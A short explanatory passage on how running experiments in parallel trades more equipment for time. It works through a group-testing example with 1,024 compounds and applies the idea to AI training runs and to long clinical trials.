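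More equipment can sometimes shorten the wait for a result. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 compounds kills a bacterium, each test takes a week, and a laboratory can test many compounds in one mixture. By testing half of the remaining compounds each week, the laboratory finds the right one in ten weeks with ten tests. With more equipment, it could divide the compounds into 32 equal groups and test 31 of the groups at the same time. If all 31 tests fail, the right compound is in the untested group. Repeating this with the 32 compounds in the right group brings the total to two weeks and 62 tests. Testing the compounds separately, all at the same time, takes one week and 1,023 tests.

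AI research has a similar tradeoff, because many of its experiments are training runs. A developer with enough chips can try a hundred designs at once, but the AI copies that think up the designs need chips too. Some experiments can't be sped up by running more of them at once. A trial that follows patients for five years can include more patients or test more drugs, but it still takes five years.
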